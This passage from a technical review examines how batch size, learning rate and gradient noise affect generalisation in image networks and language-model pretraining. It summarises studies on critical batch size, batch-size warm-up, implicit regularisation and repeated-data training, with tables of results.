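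To keep the temperature constant, the learning rate must grow in proportion to the batch size, but it cannot exceed the stability limit of about 2/λ. Suppose the highest stable learning rate is 1 and the best temperature is 0.001. A batch of 1,000 can reach this temperature with a learning rate of 1. A batch of 10,000 would need a learning rate of 10, at which training would diverge. Its temperature can be at most 0.0001, however many updates it gets.

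The measured learning rates fit this explanation only loosely. Compared with a batch size of 2,048, the temperature at the best learning rate was half as high at 16,384, and accuracy was 2.4 points lower. At 8,192 the temperature was an eighth as high, but accuracy was only 0.3 points lower. Temperature alone cannot explain these figures, though the theory assumes learning rates far below the stability limit and may not hold for such large batches.

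### The best learning rate for longer runs

Smith and colleagues tested whether a high learning rate does more than speed up training. If it doesn't, longer runs should do better with lower rates. They kept the batch size at 64 and lengthened training from 50 to 6,400 epochs. The learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the rate that gave the highest test accuracy fell only by a factor of two, and without batch normalisation it did not fall at all. Because the batch size was fixed, this suggests that the best temperature (the ratio of learning rate to batch size) for test accuracy hardly depends on the length of training.

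They then tuned the starting and final learning rates separately. For test accuracy, the best starting rate stopped changing beyond 400 epochs, while the best final rate kept falling. The best rates for test accuracy were higher at the start and lower at the end than those that minimised training loss. Noise therefore seems to help mainly early in training, which agrees with the warm-start runs of 2016.

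The LSTM behaved the same way, but the autoencoder did the opposite. Its best learning rate for test error fell as training got longer, while the best rate for training loss stayed about the same. At higher rates it overfitted before the first cut in the learning rate. Smith and colleagues concluded that stopping early mattered more than gradient noise for this model.

### The implicit penalty in SGD

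A year later, two of the same researchers proposed a different explanation. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) argues that taking finite steps changes what SGD in effect minimises.

The simplest case is full-batch gradient descent. If the weights w flowed smoothly downhill for a time η, the slope would change along the way, and they would end at about w − ηG + ½η²HG, where G is the gradient over all the data and H is the Hessian. A single step of gradient descent ends at w − ηG. Smooth flow would reach that same point if the loss were L + (η/4)|G|² instead of L, because the extra term has gradient (η/2)HG, which over a time η cancels the difference. Gradient descent therefore acts as if the loss included a penalty on steep slopes.

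For SGD, Smith, Dherin and colleagues considered a whole epoch in which each example appears once. Averaged over every possible order of the batches, the weights stay close to smooth flow on

L̃(w) = L(w) + (η/4K) · Σₖ |gₖ(w)|²

K is the number of batches in the epoch, and gₖ is the gradient of the k-th batch. Averaging over all the ways to divide N examples into batches gives

L̃(w) = L(w) + (η/4)·|G|² + (η/4B) · [(N − B)/(N − 1)] · tr(Σ)

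Here tr(Σ) measures how much the gradients of individual examples differ. SGD is therefore biased towards weights where these gradients are similar.

With small batches, the tr(Σ) term dominates and its strength depends on η/B, so different batch sizes should give similar test accuracy if the learning rate follows the linear scaling rule. With very large batches, only the penalty on the full gradient remains, and it depends on η alone. For example, if η is 0.1, |G|² is 1, tr(Σ) is 1,000 and there are 50,000 examples, the total penalty is about 0.27 for a batch of 100 and 0.027 for a batch of 10,000.

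To test the idea, they added the penalty to the loss and trained a small Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a very low learning rate, where SGD itself provides little of the penalty. Test accuracy rose significantly. The best strength for the added penalty was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate without it. Without the penalty, the best learning rate for test accuracy was 16 times the best rate for training accuracy, but adding it made the two rates equal.

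They also compared the penalty with temperature by taking several short steps on each batch before moving to the next. Sixteen steps, each a sixteenth of the usual length, produce about the same noise as one ordinary step, but the implicit penalty is 16 times weaker. With the step length tuned for each method, ordinary SGD reached 93.5% accuracy and the 16-step version 88.8%. Both ran for 400 epochs, so the 16-step version made 16 times as many updates. For this network, neither temperature nor the number of updates can be the whole explanation.

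The derivation requires the learning rate multiplied by the number of batches per epoch to be small, which Smith, Dherin and colleagues call an extreme approximation. It also describes the average of many runs and does not cover the oscillations that occur near the stability limit. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) does a similar analysis for Adam and RMSprop.

The formula does not explain why agreement between batches should help on new data. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lan, Schäfer and Liu, 2025) suggests a reason. A batch is a random sample of the training set, much as the training set is a random sample of all possible data. If the gradient varies greatly between batches, a different training set would probably have led to a very different model. In a two-dimensional example, SGD avoided a minimum that did poorly on new data, even though that minimum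 was deeper and wider than the one that did well. SGD's average test loss was 5.33, compared with about 11 or more for full-batch descent, with or without noise that did not depend on the data.

### Replacing the noise with regularisation

If small batches help by discouraging overfitting, other forms of regularisation might do the same for large ones. Shallue and colleagues had already needed additional regularisation for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At batch sizes above 16,384, they could not reach their target of 25% error within the training budget, and neither increasing the weight penalty nor adding Gaussian noise to the gradients solved the problem.

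Label smoothing reduced error by as much as one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no apparent effect at small ones, though on MNIST and Fashion MNIST it generally helped at every batch size. Training normally pushes the network to give the correct class a probability of 100%. Label smoothing lowers this target to, for example, 90% and spreads the rest over the classes, which discourages overconfident predictions.

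The ImageNet result qualifies the study's conclusion that larger batches do no harm. Large batches overfit more on this task, and the researchers had to try several remedies before one worked.

Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, tested whether the penalty on batch gradients could close the gap. They trained a ResNet-18 with batches of 128 and 5,120. In the penalised large-batch runs, they split each batch into groups of 128 images and penalised the squared length of each group's gradient. They also tried a Fisher penalty, which is the same except that the labels are drawn from the network's own predictions. They tuned the learning rate and penalty strength for each method.

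| Data | Batch of 128 | Batch of 5,120 | With gradient penalty | With Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.33% | 90.00% | 91.98% | 91.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.01% | 66.45% | 70.22% | 71.19% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.64% | 27.71% | 37.78% | 40.25% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.69% | 90.37% | 92.77% | 93.72% |

The Fisher penalty closed the gap on three of the four data sets, and the gradient penalty closed most of it on all four. With groups of 2,560 images instead of 128, both penalties gave lower CIFAR-100 accuracy than ordinary large-batch training. The theory predicts a weaker benefit with such large groups, because differences between examples largely average out. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the Fisher penalty still gave 37.71% accuracy with the larger groups.

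Novack and colleagues also warn against relying on CIFAR-10 alone. Gradient grafting, which combines the step length of one optimiser with the direction of another, closed the gap on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

### Matching SGD with the full batch

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, went further and trained a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at every step. They started from settings that suited small batches and changed them in stages:

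| Training method | Updates | Validation accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% | 0.0017 |
| Full batch, unchanged settings | 300 | 75.42% | 0.52 |
| Longer training and a slower warm-up | 3,000 | 87.36% | 0.035 |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% | 0.0017 |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% | 0.0016 |
| Penalty on groups of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% | 0.0016 |

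Gradient clipping, which shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit (here 0.25), kept training stable at a useful learning rate. Longer training and clipping removed all but 1.85 points of the original 20-point gap, so most of the gap was an optimisation problem. At that stage, full-batch training matched SGD's training loss but was still less accurate on new data. The gradient penalty and the higher learning rate closed the remaining gap. Adding the penalty to SGD raised its accuracy only to 95.81%, as one would expect if SGD already provides most of the penalty's benefit implicitly.

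The final full-batch run made 1/39 as many updates as SGD but took roughly 20 times as much computation. It made 3,000 passes through the data instead of 300, and the penalty required a second gradient calculation each time. Geiping and colleagues do not recommend the method for practical use.

These runs still used random data augmentation, which could have replaced some of the noise that full-batch training lacks. To remove this randomness, Geiping and colleagues created ten altered copies of each image before training and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, and SGD reached 95.20%. With no augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% with twice the learning rate.

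The same recipe slightly outperformed SGD on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. It did worse than SGD on VGG-16, reaching 93.91% compared with 94.42%, even with an adjusted clipping limit.

The experiment shows that a network can do well on CIFAR-10 without random batches. The penalty still uses the separate gradients of fixed groups of 32 or 128 images, so the experiment does not show that the information in small batches is unimportant. The choice of regulariser also matters. In the same study, label smoothing did not significantly improve full-batch training, and sharpness-aware minimisation applied to the full gradient gave an average accuracy of only 68.77%.

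There may also be problems for which no added penalty is enough. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) discusses a theoretical result in which SGD does better on new data than full-batch descent, and regularising the training loss need not close the gap. The problems are specially constructed, so the result limits what anyone can prove in general but does not contradict the CIFAR-10 experiments.

### How both claims can be true

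Large batches can generalise worse under one training recipe and still match small batches under a better one. In the Wide-ResNet experiment, accuracy fell at very large batch sizes even with the same number of updates and a tuned learning rate. In the full-batch experiment, additional regularisation brought accuracy back to the level of SGD. Lavie and colleagues combine these findings in a 2026 review, where they write that generalisation can get worse when gradient noise becomes too weak, unless other regularisers compensate.

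Even if noise matters, random batches are not essential, and the harm from large batches may begin only at very large sizes. On CIFAR-10, batches of 8,192, about a sixth of the training set, did almost as well as batches of 2,048.

Equal updates and a well-chosen learning rate are not always enough to close the gap, which counts against the view that speed is the only real limit. A very large batch may also require a new regulariser, and the searches by Shallue and colleagues and by Geiping and colleagues show that several reasonable choices can fail. The regulariser can also use up the time the large batch was supposed to save. The gradient penalty roughly doubles the work in each step, so a large batch that needs it must at least halve the number of steps to break even.

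## Language models that see each text once

Most of the image networks described so far were trained on each picture dozens or hundreds of times. Developers of language models usually have enough text to use each piece only once in a run. In this single-pass training, every batch is new to the model, so its loss on a batch just before the update is an estimate of its loss on new text. The gap between training and test loss is therefore close to zero unless the collection contains many duplicates.

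Training on each text only once rules out the failure that Keskar and colleagues reported, in which a large-batch model fitted the training data as well as a small-batch model but did worse on test data, because there is little to overfit when no example repeats. Training with a large batch can still produce a worse model from the same amount of text, because it makes fewer updates, but then the training loss is worse too.

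When a model sees each text only once, an epoch budget becomes a token budget, so every batch size processes the same amount of text. Under a step budget, a batch 16 times as large needs 16 times as much fresh text.

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to this loss, so raising the loss by 0.01 raises perplexity by about 1%.

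### Whether noise still helps

Even without overfitting, gradient noise might steer training towards better weights. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested this by training the same networks on fresh and on repeated data. They trained GPT-2-small, an early language model, on web text from C4, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with five million images. They also trained a network on ImageNet, where they approximated fresh data with ten epochs of altered copies of the images.

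They compared batch sizes at equal numbers of steps. With repeated data, the larger batches did better at first, but they levelled off at a higher test loss and the smaller batches overtook them. With fresh data, the larger batches stayed ahead throughout. Larger batches use more data in the same number of steps, so their lead alone proves little. It is more informative that the smaller batches overtook them only when the data were repeated.

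Noise might have caused this result by sending training to a different and worse region, or just by scattering the weights around the path that noiseless training would take, which Vyas and colleagues call the "golden path". They proved that, for a bowl-shaped loss with noise of constant strength, the amount of noise doesn't change the average position of the weights, and more noise only raises the average loss.

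An experiment on real networks trained one model with small batches and another with large ones, then raised the small batch size to match the large one. The loss fell sharply and then followed the large-batch curve. For GPT-2-small, it followed that curve shifted to the right, because the model had made less progress. When a large batch was reduced instead, the loss jumped and then followed the small-batch curve. If noise had sent the models to different regions, changing the batch size should not have brought the curves together so quickly. Models trained with different amounts of noise also learned similar functions once the noise was equal.

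Noise might have helped by acting as a regulariser, since Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay can improve single-pass training. They acknowledge that noise does help training escape a bad minimum in specially constructed problems. Their language model was small by current standards, but the experiment is good evidence that the advantage of small batches in ordinary single-pass training is that each update takes less computation.

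### More text allows larger batches

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) measured how large a batch can get before it wastes text, using language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. (This is a different team from the one that developed the noisy quadratic model.) They trained each model on C4 with batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio then widely regarded as the most efficient use of computation. They used each model's final loss as the target for all other batch sizes.

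They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch that reaches this target with at most 20% more text than the batch of 256 sequences. Nobody could know in advance how long each run would take, which makes it hard to plan a falling learning rate. The team therefore kept the learning rate constant after warm-up and evaluated a running average of the weights, which smooths out noise in a similar way. Their fitted curves give these values:

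| Weights | Training tokens | Critical batch size, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.38 million |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 0.49 million |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 0.71 million |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 0.97 million |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 1.30 million |

Model size and the amount of text grow together in the table, so it can't show which of them affects the critical batch size. To separate them, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained models of different sizes, each to the loss it reaches with 3.1 billion tokens. The critical batch size hardly changed, and their fit implies that doubling the number of weights raises it by only about 6%. When they kept the model at 302 million weights and varied the text from about a quarter to four times the usual amount, the critical batch size rose much as it does in the table. Context length made little difference,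 and neither did whether they made a model wider or deeper.

They summarised the effect of the amount of text in a formula:

B* = 22.91 · D^0.47

The formula reproduces the team's forecasts if B* counts sequences of 512 tokens and D is in millions of tokens, although the caption beside the forecasts gives D in billions. For 1 billion training tokens, D is 1,000 and D^0.47 is 25.7, so the critical batch size is about 589 sequences, or 0.30 million tokens. For 100 billion tokens, it is about 5,100 sequences, or 2.6 million tokens.

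*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) applies the same formula with both quantities in tokens, which gives 0.39 million and 3.4 million. The earlier, lower figures fit the measurements better. For 3.1 billion training tokens, the measured value was 0.49 million. The formula predicts 0.51 million with batch size in sequences and training data in millions of tokens, and 0.66 million with both in tokens. The unit error probably did no harm in that study, because it reduced each result by 20% and then rounded down to a power of two.

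Doubling the training text raises the critical batch size by only about 39%, so training at that size takes more steps as the text grows, about 11 times as many for 100 times as much text. Adding processors can therefore offset only part of the extra work.

The formula is less certain for large runs. The longest runs it is based on used about 25 billion tokens, so even the 100-billion figure is an extrapolation. For the 2.07-trillion-token run that Tao and colleagues described, the formula gives about 11 million tokens, less than half the run's final batch size. Under McCandlish and colleagues' definition, E_min/S_min, the fitted curve for the largest model gives 5.7 million tokens instead of 1.3 million.

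### Why the amount of text matters

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues also derived a law of this kind for linear regression trained by SGD on D fresh examples. Let n be the number of steps and η the learning rate, and let s = ηn. The curvature in the i-th direction falls as i^(−a), and that direction's share of the initial error falls as i^(−b). If b lies between a and 2a + 1, the error above the lowest possible value is, up to constant factors,

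s^(−(b−1)/a) + s^(1/a)/D

The part that shrinks with s is what remains of the initial error. The part that grows with s comes from noise, and more data reduces it. The two are equal when s = D^(a/b), which gives the lowest total up to a constant. Since stability puts a fixed ceiling on η, the number of steps must be at least about D^(a/b). The largest batch that wastes no data is then

B = D/n ≈ D^(1 − a/b)

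With a = 1.5 and b = 3, the batch can grow as the square root of the data. Ignoring constants, a million examples would then need roughly 1,000 steps with batches of 1,000. But if b is smaller than a, the initial error dominates and the best batch size is 1, regardless of the amount of data. The derivation explains why more data can allow larger batches, but it does not predict the exponent of 0.47 for a language model trained with Adam.

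The paper explains the weak effect of model size by arguing that very wide networks, if set up suitably, all learn in nearly the same way. Beyond some width, widening the network further would then not change its training curve at any given batch size, so its critical batch size would also stay the same.

### Measuring the limit during a run

A single critical batch size for a whole run hides changes along the way. Merrill, Arora and colleagues, in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it at many points in the training of two language models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, which have about one billion and seven billion weights. Their branching method works like this:

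1. Take the weights saved at some point in training, together with the batch size and learning rate in use.
2. Continue training from there in several separate branches. In each, multiply the batch size by a different factor k and the learning rate by √k.
3. Train every branch on the same amount of text, here two billion tokens.
4. Increase k until the final loss is more than 0.01 above that of some smaller batch. The last batch size before this happens is the critical one.

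The loss jumps after the batch size changes, and two billion tokens of training give it time to recover. The method assumes that a branch that has caught up by then will not fall behind later. It needs far less computation than training a full model at every batch size.

For both models, the critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each). This similarity supports the finding that model size has little effect on the critical batch size. The gradient noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses it to choose a batch size for a language model.

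The figure of 17 million depends on somewhat arbitrary choices by Merrill and colleagues. They note that a longer recovery period might give larger values, and that they did not derive the tolerance of 0.01 from a statistical test. Two billion tokens are only about 120 steps at 17 million tokens per batch. The levelling-off is also hard to reconcile with a law under which the critical batch size keeps growing roughly as the square root of the data, and they leave this conflict unresolved.

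### Growing the batch during training

Because the critical batch size rises during training, Merrill and colleagues trained OLMo 1B with batch-size warm-up. They started with 1,024 documents per batch and doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. Each time, they also multiplied the learning rate by √2. After 608 billion tokens, they trained all runs for another 50 billion while reducing the learning rate to zero.

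| Batch size, in documents | Steps saved | Loss before the final phase | Loss after it | Loss on answers to test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | none | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

The growing batch reached the lowest training loss, with 43% fewer steps than the small batch. The differences in loss were small, though, and after the final phase all were below 0.01, the tolerance that defined the critical batch size. The large fixed batch ended with a loss 0.002 higher than the small batch and took a quarter as many steps, so a team that needs to finish training quickly might well prefer it to the growing batch.

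The last column shows how well each model predicted the correct answers to test questions, measured in bits per byte. The small batch did best and the large batch did worst. Merrill and colleagues argue that warm-up does not harm performance on such tasks, because it did well on two other text collections and task performance is hard to measure precisely. Each setting was run only once, so the table does not show whether the small difference on questions is real.

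Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, also recommend growing the batch. They trained two language models of the Qwen3 design, both with a fixed batch of 4 million tokens and with a batch that grew from 2 million to 4, 5 and then 6 million, changing every 125 billion tokens. The growing batch gave a lower training loss and better scores on two knowledge tests. Over 500 billion tokens, it takes about 140,000 steps, compared with 125,000 for the fixed batch. The models therefore learned more from the same amount of text, but training would take slightly longer on ideal hardware.

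The gain also depends on other settings. When Zhou and colleagues reduced weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01, the advantage of the growing batch nearly vanished by the end of training. Raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size brought no improvement. They suggest that the higher rate amplifies the noise again and cancels the benefit of the larger batch. Merrill and colleagues raised the rate in this way to save steps, but did not test warm-up without raising the rate.

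Neither schedule adjusts itself to the run in progress. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, let the distance of the weights from their starting point determine the batch size. They moved the initial weights of OLMo2 models by various distances in random directions and measured the gradient noise there. For the model with one billion weights, the variance at distance d was roughly

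95 + 0.0084 · d^1.49

At this rate the variance doubles by a distance of about 530, and doubling the batch would bring it back down. In the experiments, a batch that grew with distance gave a lower validation loss than either a small or a large fixed batch for the same number of tokens. It took less than a tenth as many steps as the small batch. The noise measurements come from moving the weights randomly, but training moves them in particular directions, so the formula may not describe the noise during a real run, and the training results are better evidence for the method.

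### Training with a batch of one

The other way to avoid wasting text is to use very small batches throughout. For batches as small as a single sequence, Marek and colleagues had to raise β₂, the constant that controls how quickly old gradients fade from Adam's running average of squared gradients. Their rule keeps the half-life of a gradient's weight the same in tokens. When the batch size changes from B to B′, this requires

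β₂′ = β₂^(B′/B)

For example, when the batch size falls from 16 sequences to one, the rule raises β₂ from 0.95 to 0.95^(1/16), or about 0.997. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues had also found that small batches need a higher β₂, but they searched for good values and did not propose a rule.

Adam's other averaging constant, β₁, controls the running average of the gradients themselves. The usual value of 0.9 worked well at every batch size. The best learning rate rose only about threefold between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, whereas scaling it by the square-root rule would have raised it 32-fold.

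Marek and colleagues then tried larger models, again with batches of one sequence. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, SGD without momentum did as well as AdamW with batches of 512, and Adam did better. But they took the AdamW baseline's settings from GPT-3 without tuning them, while they tried four learning rates for SGD. For a model with 124 million weights, they tuned the learning rate of every method. Adam with a batch of one then only matched AdamW with 512, and SGD was slightly worse. This comparison with equal tuning supports the claim that models learn as much from the same text with tiny batches as with larger ones, but not that they learn more.

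Small batches were also easier to tune. With a batch of one, nearly every value of the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ in the search gave close to the best loss, whereas with large batches the loss rose sharply away from the best values. Marek and colleagues suggest that training with large batches under a token budget requires long steps, which depend on how the loss behaves far from the current weights and so are harder to choose well. This would explain why plain SGD is competitive only when batches are small. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues had rejected SGD without momentum as significantly worse than Adam, but their smallest batch was 64 sequences.

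These results led Marek and colleagues to criticise gradient accumulation. When a processor's memory is too small for the desired batch, practitioners often compute the gradients of several smaller batches one after another and add them up before updating the weights. Accumulating 16 small batches takes as much computation as making 16 separate updates, but it changes the weights only once and requires extra memory for the running total. If models learn at least as well per token from small batches, delaying the update has no benefit.

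They make an exception for data-parallel training over slow connections, where accumulating gradients means fewer exchanges between devices. A larger batch then saves time but not computation.

Small batches can also save memory because they work with optimisers that store very little. Fine-tuning a model with Adam and gradient accumulation at full numerical precision takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 64 gigabytes for a model with four billion weights. Adafactor, a relative of Adam, stores only row and column totals of the squared gradients, which eliminates most of the memory used by the optimiser. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned the four-billion-weight model Gemma 3 on mathematics problems, Adafactor with a batch of one gave the best balance between memory and performance.

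### How the optimiser changes the limit

With a better optimiser, large batches can waste less text. Muon, for instance, takes the running average of each weight matrix's gradients and rescales it so that the update is about equally strong in all the directions the matrix uses. Essential AI found that Muon keeps its advantage over AdamW at very large batch sizes. Shampoo and SOAP, which combines Shampoo with Adam, also use the matrix structure of the weights.

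Dang and colleagues published a comparison in October 2026 showing that the ranking of these methods depends on the batch size. Their runs made about 13,000 updates with batches of 128,000 tokens but only about 800 with batches of two million. SOAP led by at most 0.012 at the smaller sizes and trailed Shampoo by 0.021 at two million. Muon beat Shampoo by 0.0035 at 512,000 tokens and lost to it by 0.0037 at two million. Developers choose between optimisers based on margins like these, often after testing only one batch size.

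The explanation starts from a simplified optimiser that moves each weight by a fixed amount, using only the sign of its averaged gradient. When noise hides the slope, the sign is right only slightly more often than chance, and this advantage grows in proportion to √B, where B is the batch size. The learning rate then needs to grow only as √B to cover the same distance in fewer steps. Once the sign is nearly always right, a larger batch can't improve it, and the learning rate must grow in proportion to B. A network contains directions of both kinds, so no single rule for the learning rate suits all of them.

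An experiment on a language model supports this. Dang and colleagues took a Muon run with batches of 128,000 tokens and raised the batch size to two million at several points, which increased the loss compared with keeping the smaller batches. They repeated the change but kept small-batch updates in the 768 directions, out of about 85 million, where the loss curves most sharply. For most of training, this removed 35% to 59.5% of the extra loss. Keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions instead changed the extra loss by at most 3%.

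A tiny share of directions therefore accounts for much of the disadvantage of a larger batch, at least in the short term. The team measured the loss after another 134 million tokens, not at the end of training. The effect also disappeared late in the run, when the learning rate had fallen.

### Why recent studies prefer different batch sizes

Studies from 2026 appear to disagree about which batch size is best. Zhou and colleagues found that smaller batches were ahead early in training but larger ones later overtook them, so the best batch size grew as training went on. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no difference between batch sizes. Its experiment used a model with 208 million weights, trained on 10.4 billion tokens with a variant of Muon that keeps the size of each weight matrix fixed. The best loss varied by at most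 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and one million tokens, and by at most 0.004 when batches of two million were included.

The two studies probably disagree because they set the learning rate differently. The token budget does not explain the disagreement, since both compare batch sizes at equal numbers of tokens. When Zhou and colleagues compared loss curves, they used one constant learning rate for every batch size. At a constant rate, gradient noise keeps the loss above a floor that is higher for small batches, so larger batches overtake them as they approach it. The other study tuned the learning rate for each batch size and lowered it during training, which lets small batches reach a lower loss.

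The OLMo runs show the same effect within one experiment. Before the final phase, while the learning rate was still high, the run with the small fixed batch had a higher loss than the run with the large one. After the learning rate had fallen to zero, the small-batch run had a slightly lower loss.

Dang and colleagues and Fazla and colleagues also fix the number of tokens in their comparisons. None of these four studies fixes the number of steps or the training time, and fixing either would favour larger batches. In the 208-million-weight experiment, going from 256,000 to two million tokens per batch cut the number of steps from about 40,000 to about 5,000 and raised perplexity by at most 0.4%. With enough processors, the larger batch makes training up to eight times as fast with almost no loss in quality, but it saves almost no time on a single processor that is already fully busy.

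Marek and colleagues prefer small batches but reach a similar practical conclusion. They recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware working at full speed, which can be a few thousand tokens on one device and many millions on a large cluster.

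## Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

Single-pass training needs new text for every step, and developers may run short of it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. If trends continued, language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) put the growth of web text at 3% a year, while the computation spent on training grows fourfold. At those rates, five years would bring about 1,000 times as much computation but only 16% more text. Developers could use the extra computation to train on the same text many times, but that makes overfitting possible again, and with it the original question of whether large batches generalise worse.

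### What a repeated token is worth

A few repetitions cost little. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that, for the same amount of computation, up to four epochs on repeated text gave almost the same loss as fresh text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, put a number on each repetition. Suppose a model trains for several epochs on U different tokens, processing D tokens in total, and ends up as good as a model trained once on U_eq fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token is then

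(U_eq − U) / (D − U)

Suppose four epochs on 1 billion tokens do as well as one epoch on 3.4 billion fresh tokens. The 3 billion repeated tokens then replace 2.4 billion fresh ones, so each is worth 0.8 of a fresh token. In the main experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to one half after about five epochs in runs that processed 20 tokens per weight in total, and after about ten epochs in runs that processed 300.

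Eventually, more epochs make the model worse. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that validation loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached that point sooner. Chai and Xiong found that, with a fixed amount of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with two billion. A larger model has less text per weight, and in their measurements each repetition did more harm when there was less text per weight.

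### Fixed text and unlimited computation

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens to find out how good a model can get when text is limited but computation is not. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs raised the validation loss, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. When weight decay, learning rate and epochs were tuned for each model, larger models again did better than smaller ones, and the loss fell towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. For models with 300 million weights, the estimated limit was 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen for the group.

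In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added another regulariser to strong weight decay. At each step, their models also learned to predict the next token from a copy of the text with randomly chosen tokens hidden. For a model with 1.4 billion weights and 100 million tokens of text, this lowered the validation loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that with 200 to 400 million tokens, the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

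Both teams kept the batch size fixed. Kim and colleagues used 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Smaller batches had done better in their single-epoch comparison, and 64 was the smallest size practical on their hardware. Xu and colleagues used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the same amount of text per batch. Neither team tested whether repetition changes the best batch size.

### The best batch size for repeated text

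Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, ran that test in October 2026. The models had 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion weights, and all trained on the same 1 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each model and batch size, Min searched for the best learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs. These are the lowest validation losses, with the number of epochs in brackets:

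| Batch size, in sequences | 153 million weights | 474 million weights | 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | not tested | not tested | 3.017 (20) |
| 32 | 3.350 (88) | 3.113 (32) | 3.001 (20) |
| 64 | 3.332 (112) | 3.093 (32) | 2.977 (20) |
| 128 | 3.341 (72) | 3.101 (40) | 2.998 (16) |
| 256 | 3.360 (48) | 3.102 (32) | 3.037 (12) |
| 512 | 3.416 (40) | 3.136 (24) | 3.124 (8) |

For all three models, the loss is lowest at a batch size of 64 sequences and rises on either side. Going from 64 to 512 raises the largest model's loss by 0.147, which means about 16% higher perplexity. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when Min repeated the runs for batch sizes from 32 to 256 on three separately drawn collections of text, the standard deviation of the loss was at most about 0.003.

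A batch of 64 sequences, or 262,000 tokens, is small for models of this size. Min compared it with two published formulas for single-pass training, which give batch sizes of 1.23 million and 0.75 million tokens for a run with the same total computation. Public training recipes for models of similar size use 512 to 2,048 sequences.

The best number of epochs also depends heavily on the training recipe. Chai and Xiong found that about 15 epochs was best for their model with 127 million weights, also on 1 billion tokens. Min's slightly larger model kept improving for 112 epochs with batches of 64, and for 40 with batches of 512. The two studies used different optimisers and text, but Chai and Xiong also kept one recipe throughout, so the text itself probably doesn't set the limit at 15 epochs.

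### Lower training loss, higher validation loss

A U-shaped curve alone does not show that large batches generalise worse. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) reports the same shape in single-pass training, where overfitting plays no part. The experiment covered two small language models, with batches of 16 to 1,024 sequences and 11 learning rates at each batch size.

Min's stronger evidence comes from comparing training and validation loss during the runs of the largest model. Early on, training loss was higher with batches of 512 than with batches of 64, as expected with an eighth as many updates per epoch. Later, training loss was lower with batches of 512, but validation loss stayed higher and eventually rose. Too little optimisation cannot explain this, because the large-batch model had learned its training text better. Longer training did not help either, since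 the loss with batches of 512 was 3.124 after 8 epochs and 3.198 after 12.

Keskar and colleagues, and later Smith and colleagues, reported the same pattern for image networks. Vyas and colleagues saw small batches overtake large ones on repeated text. Min searched over weight decay and epochs, which makes poor tuning a less likely cause.

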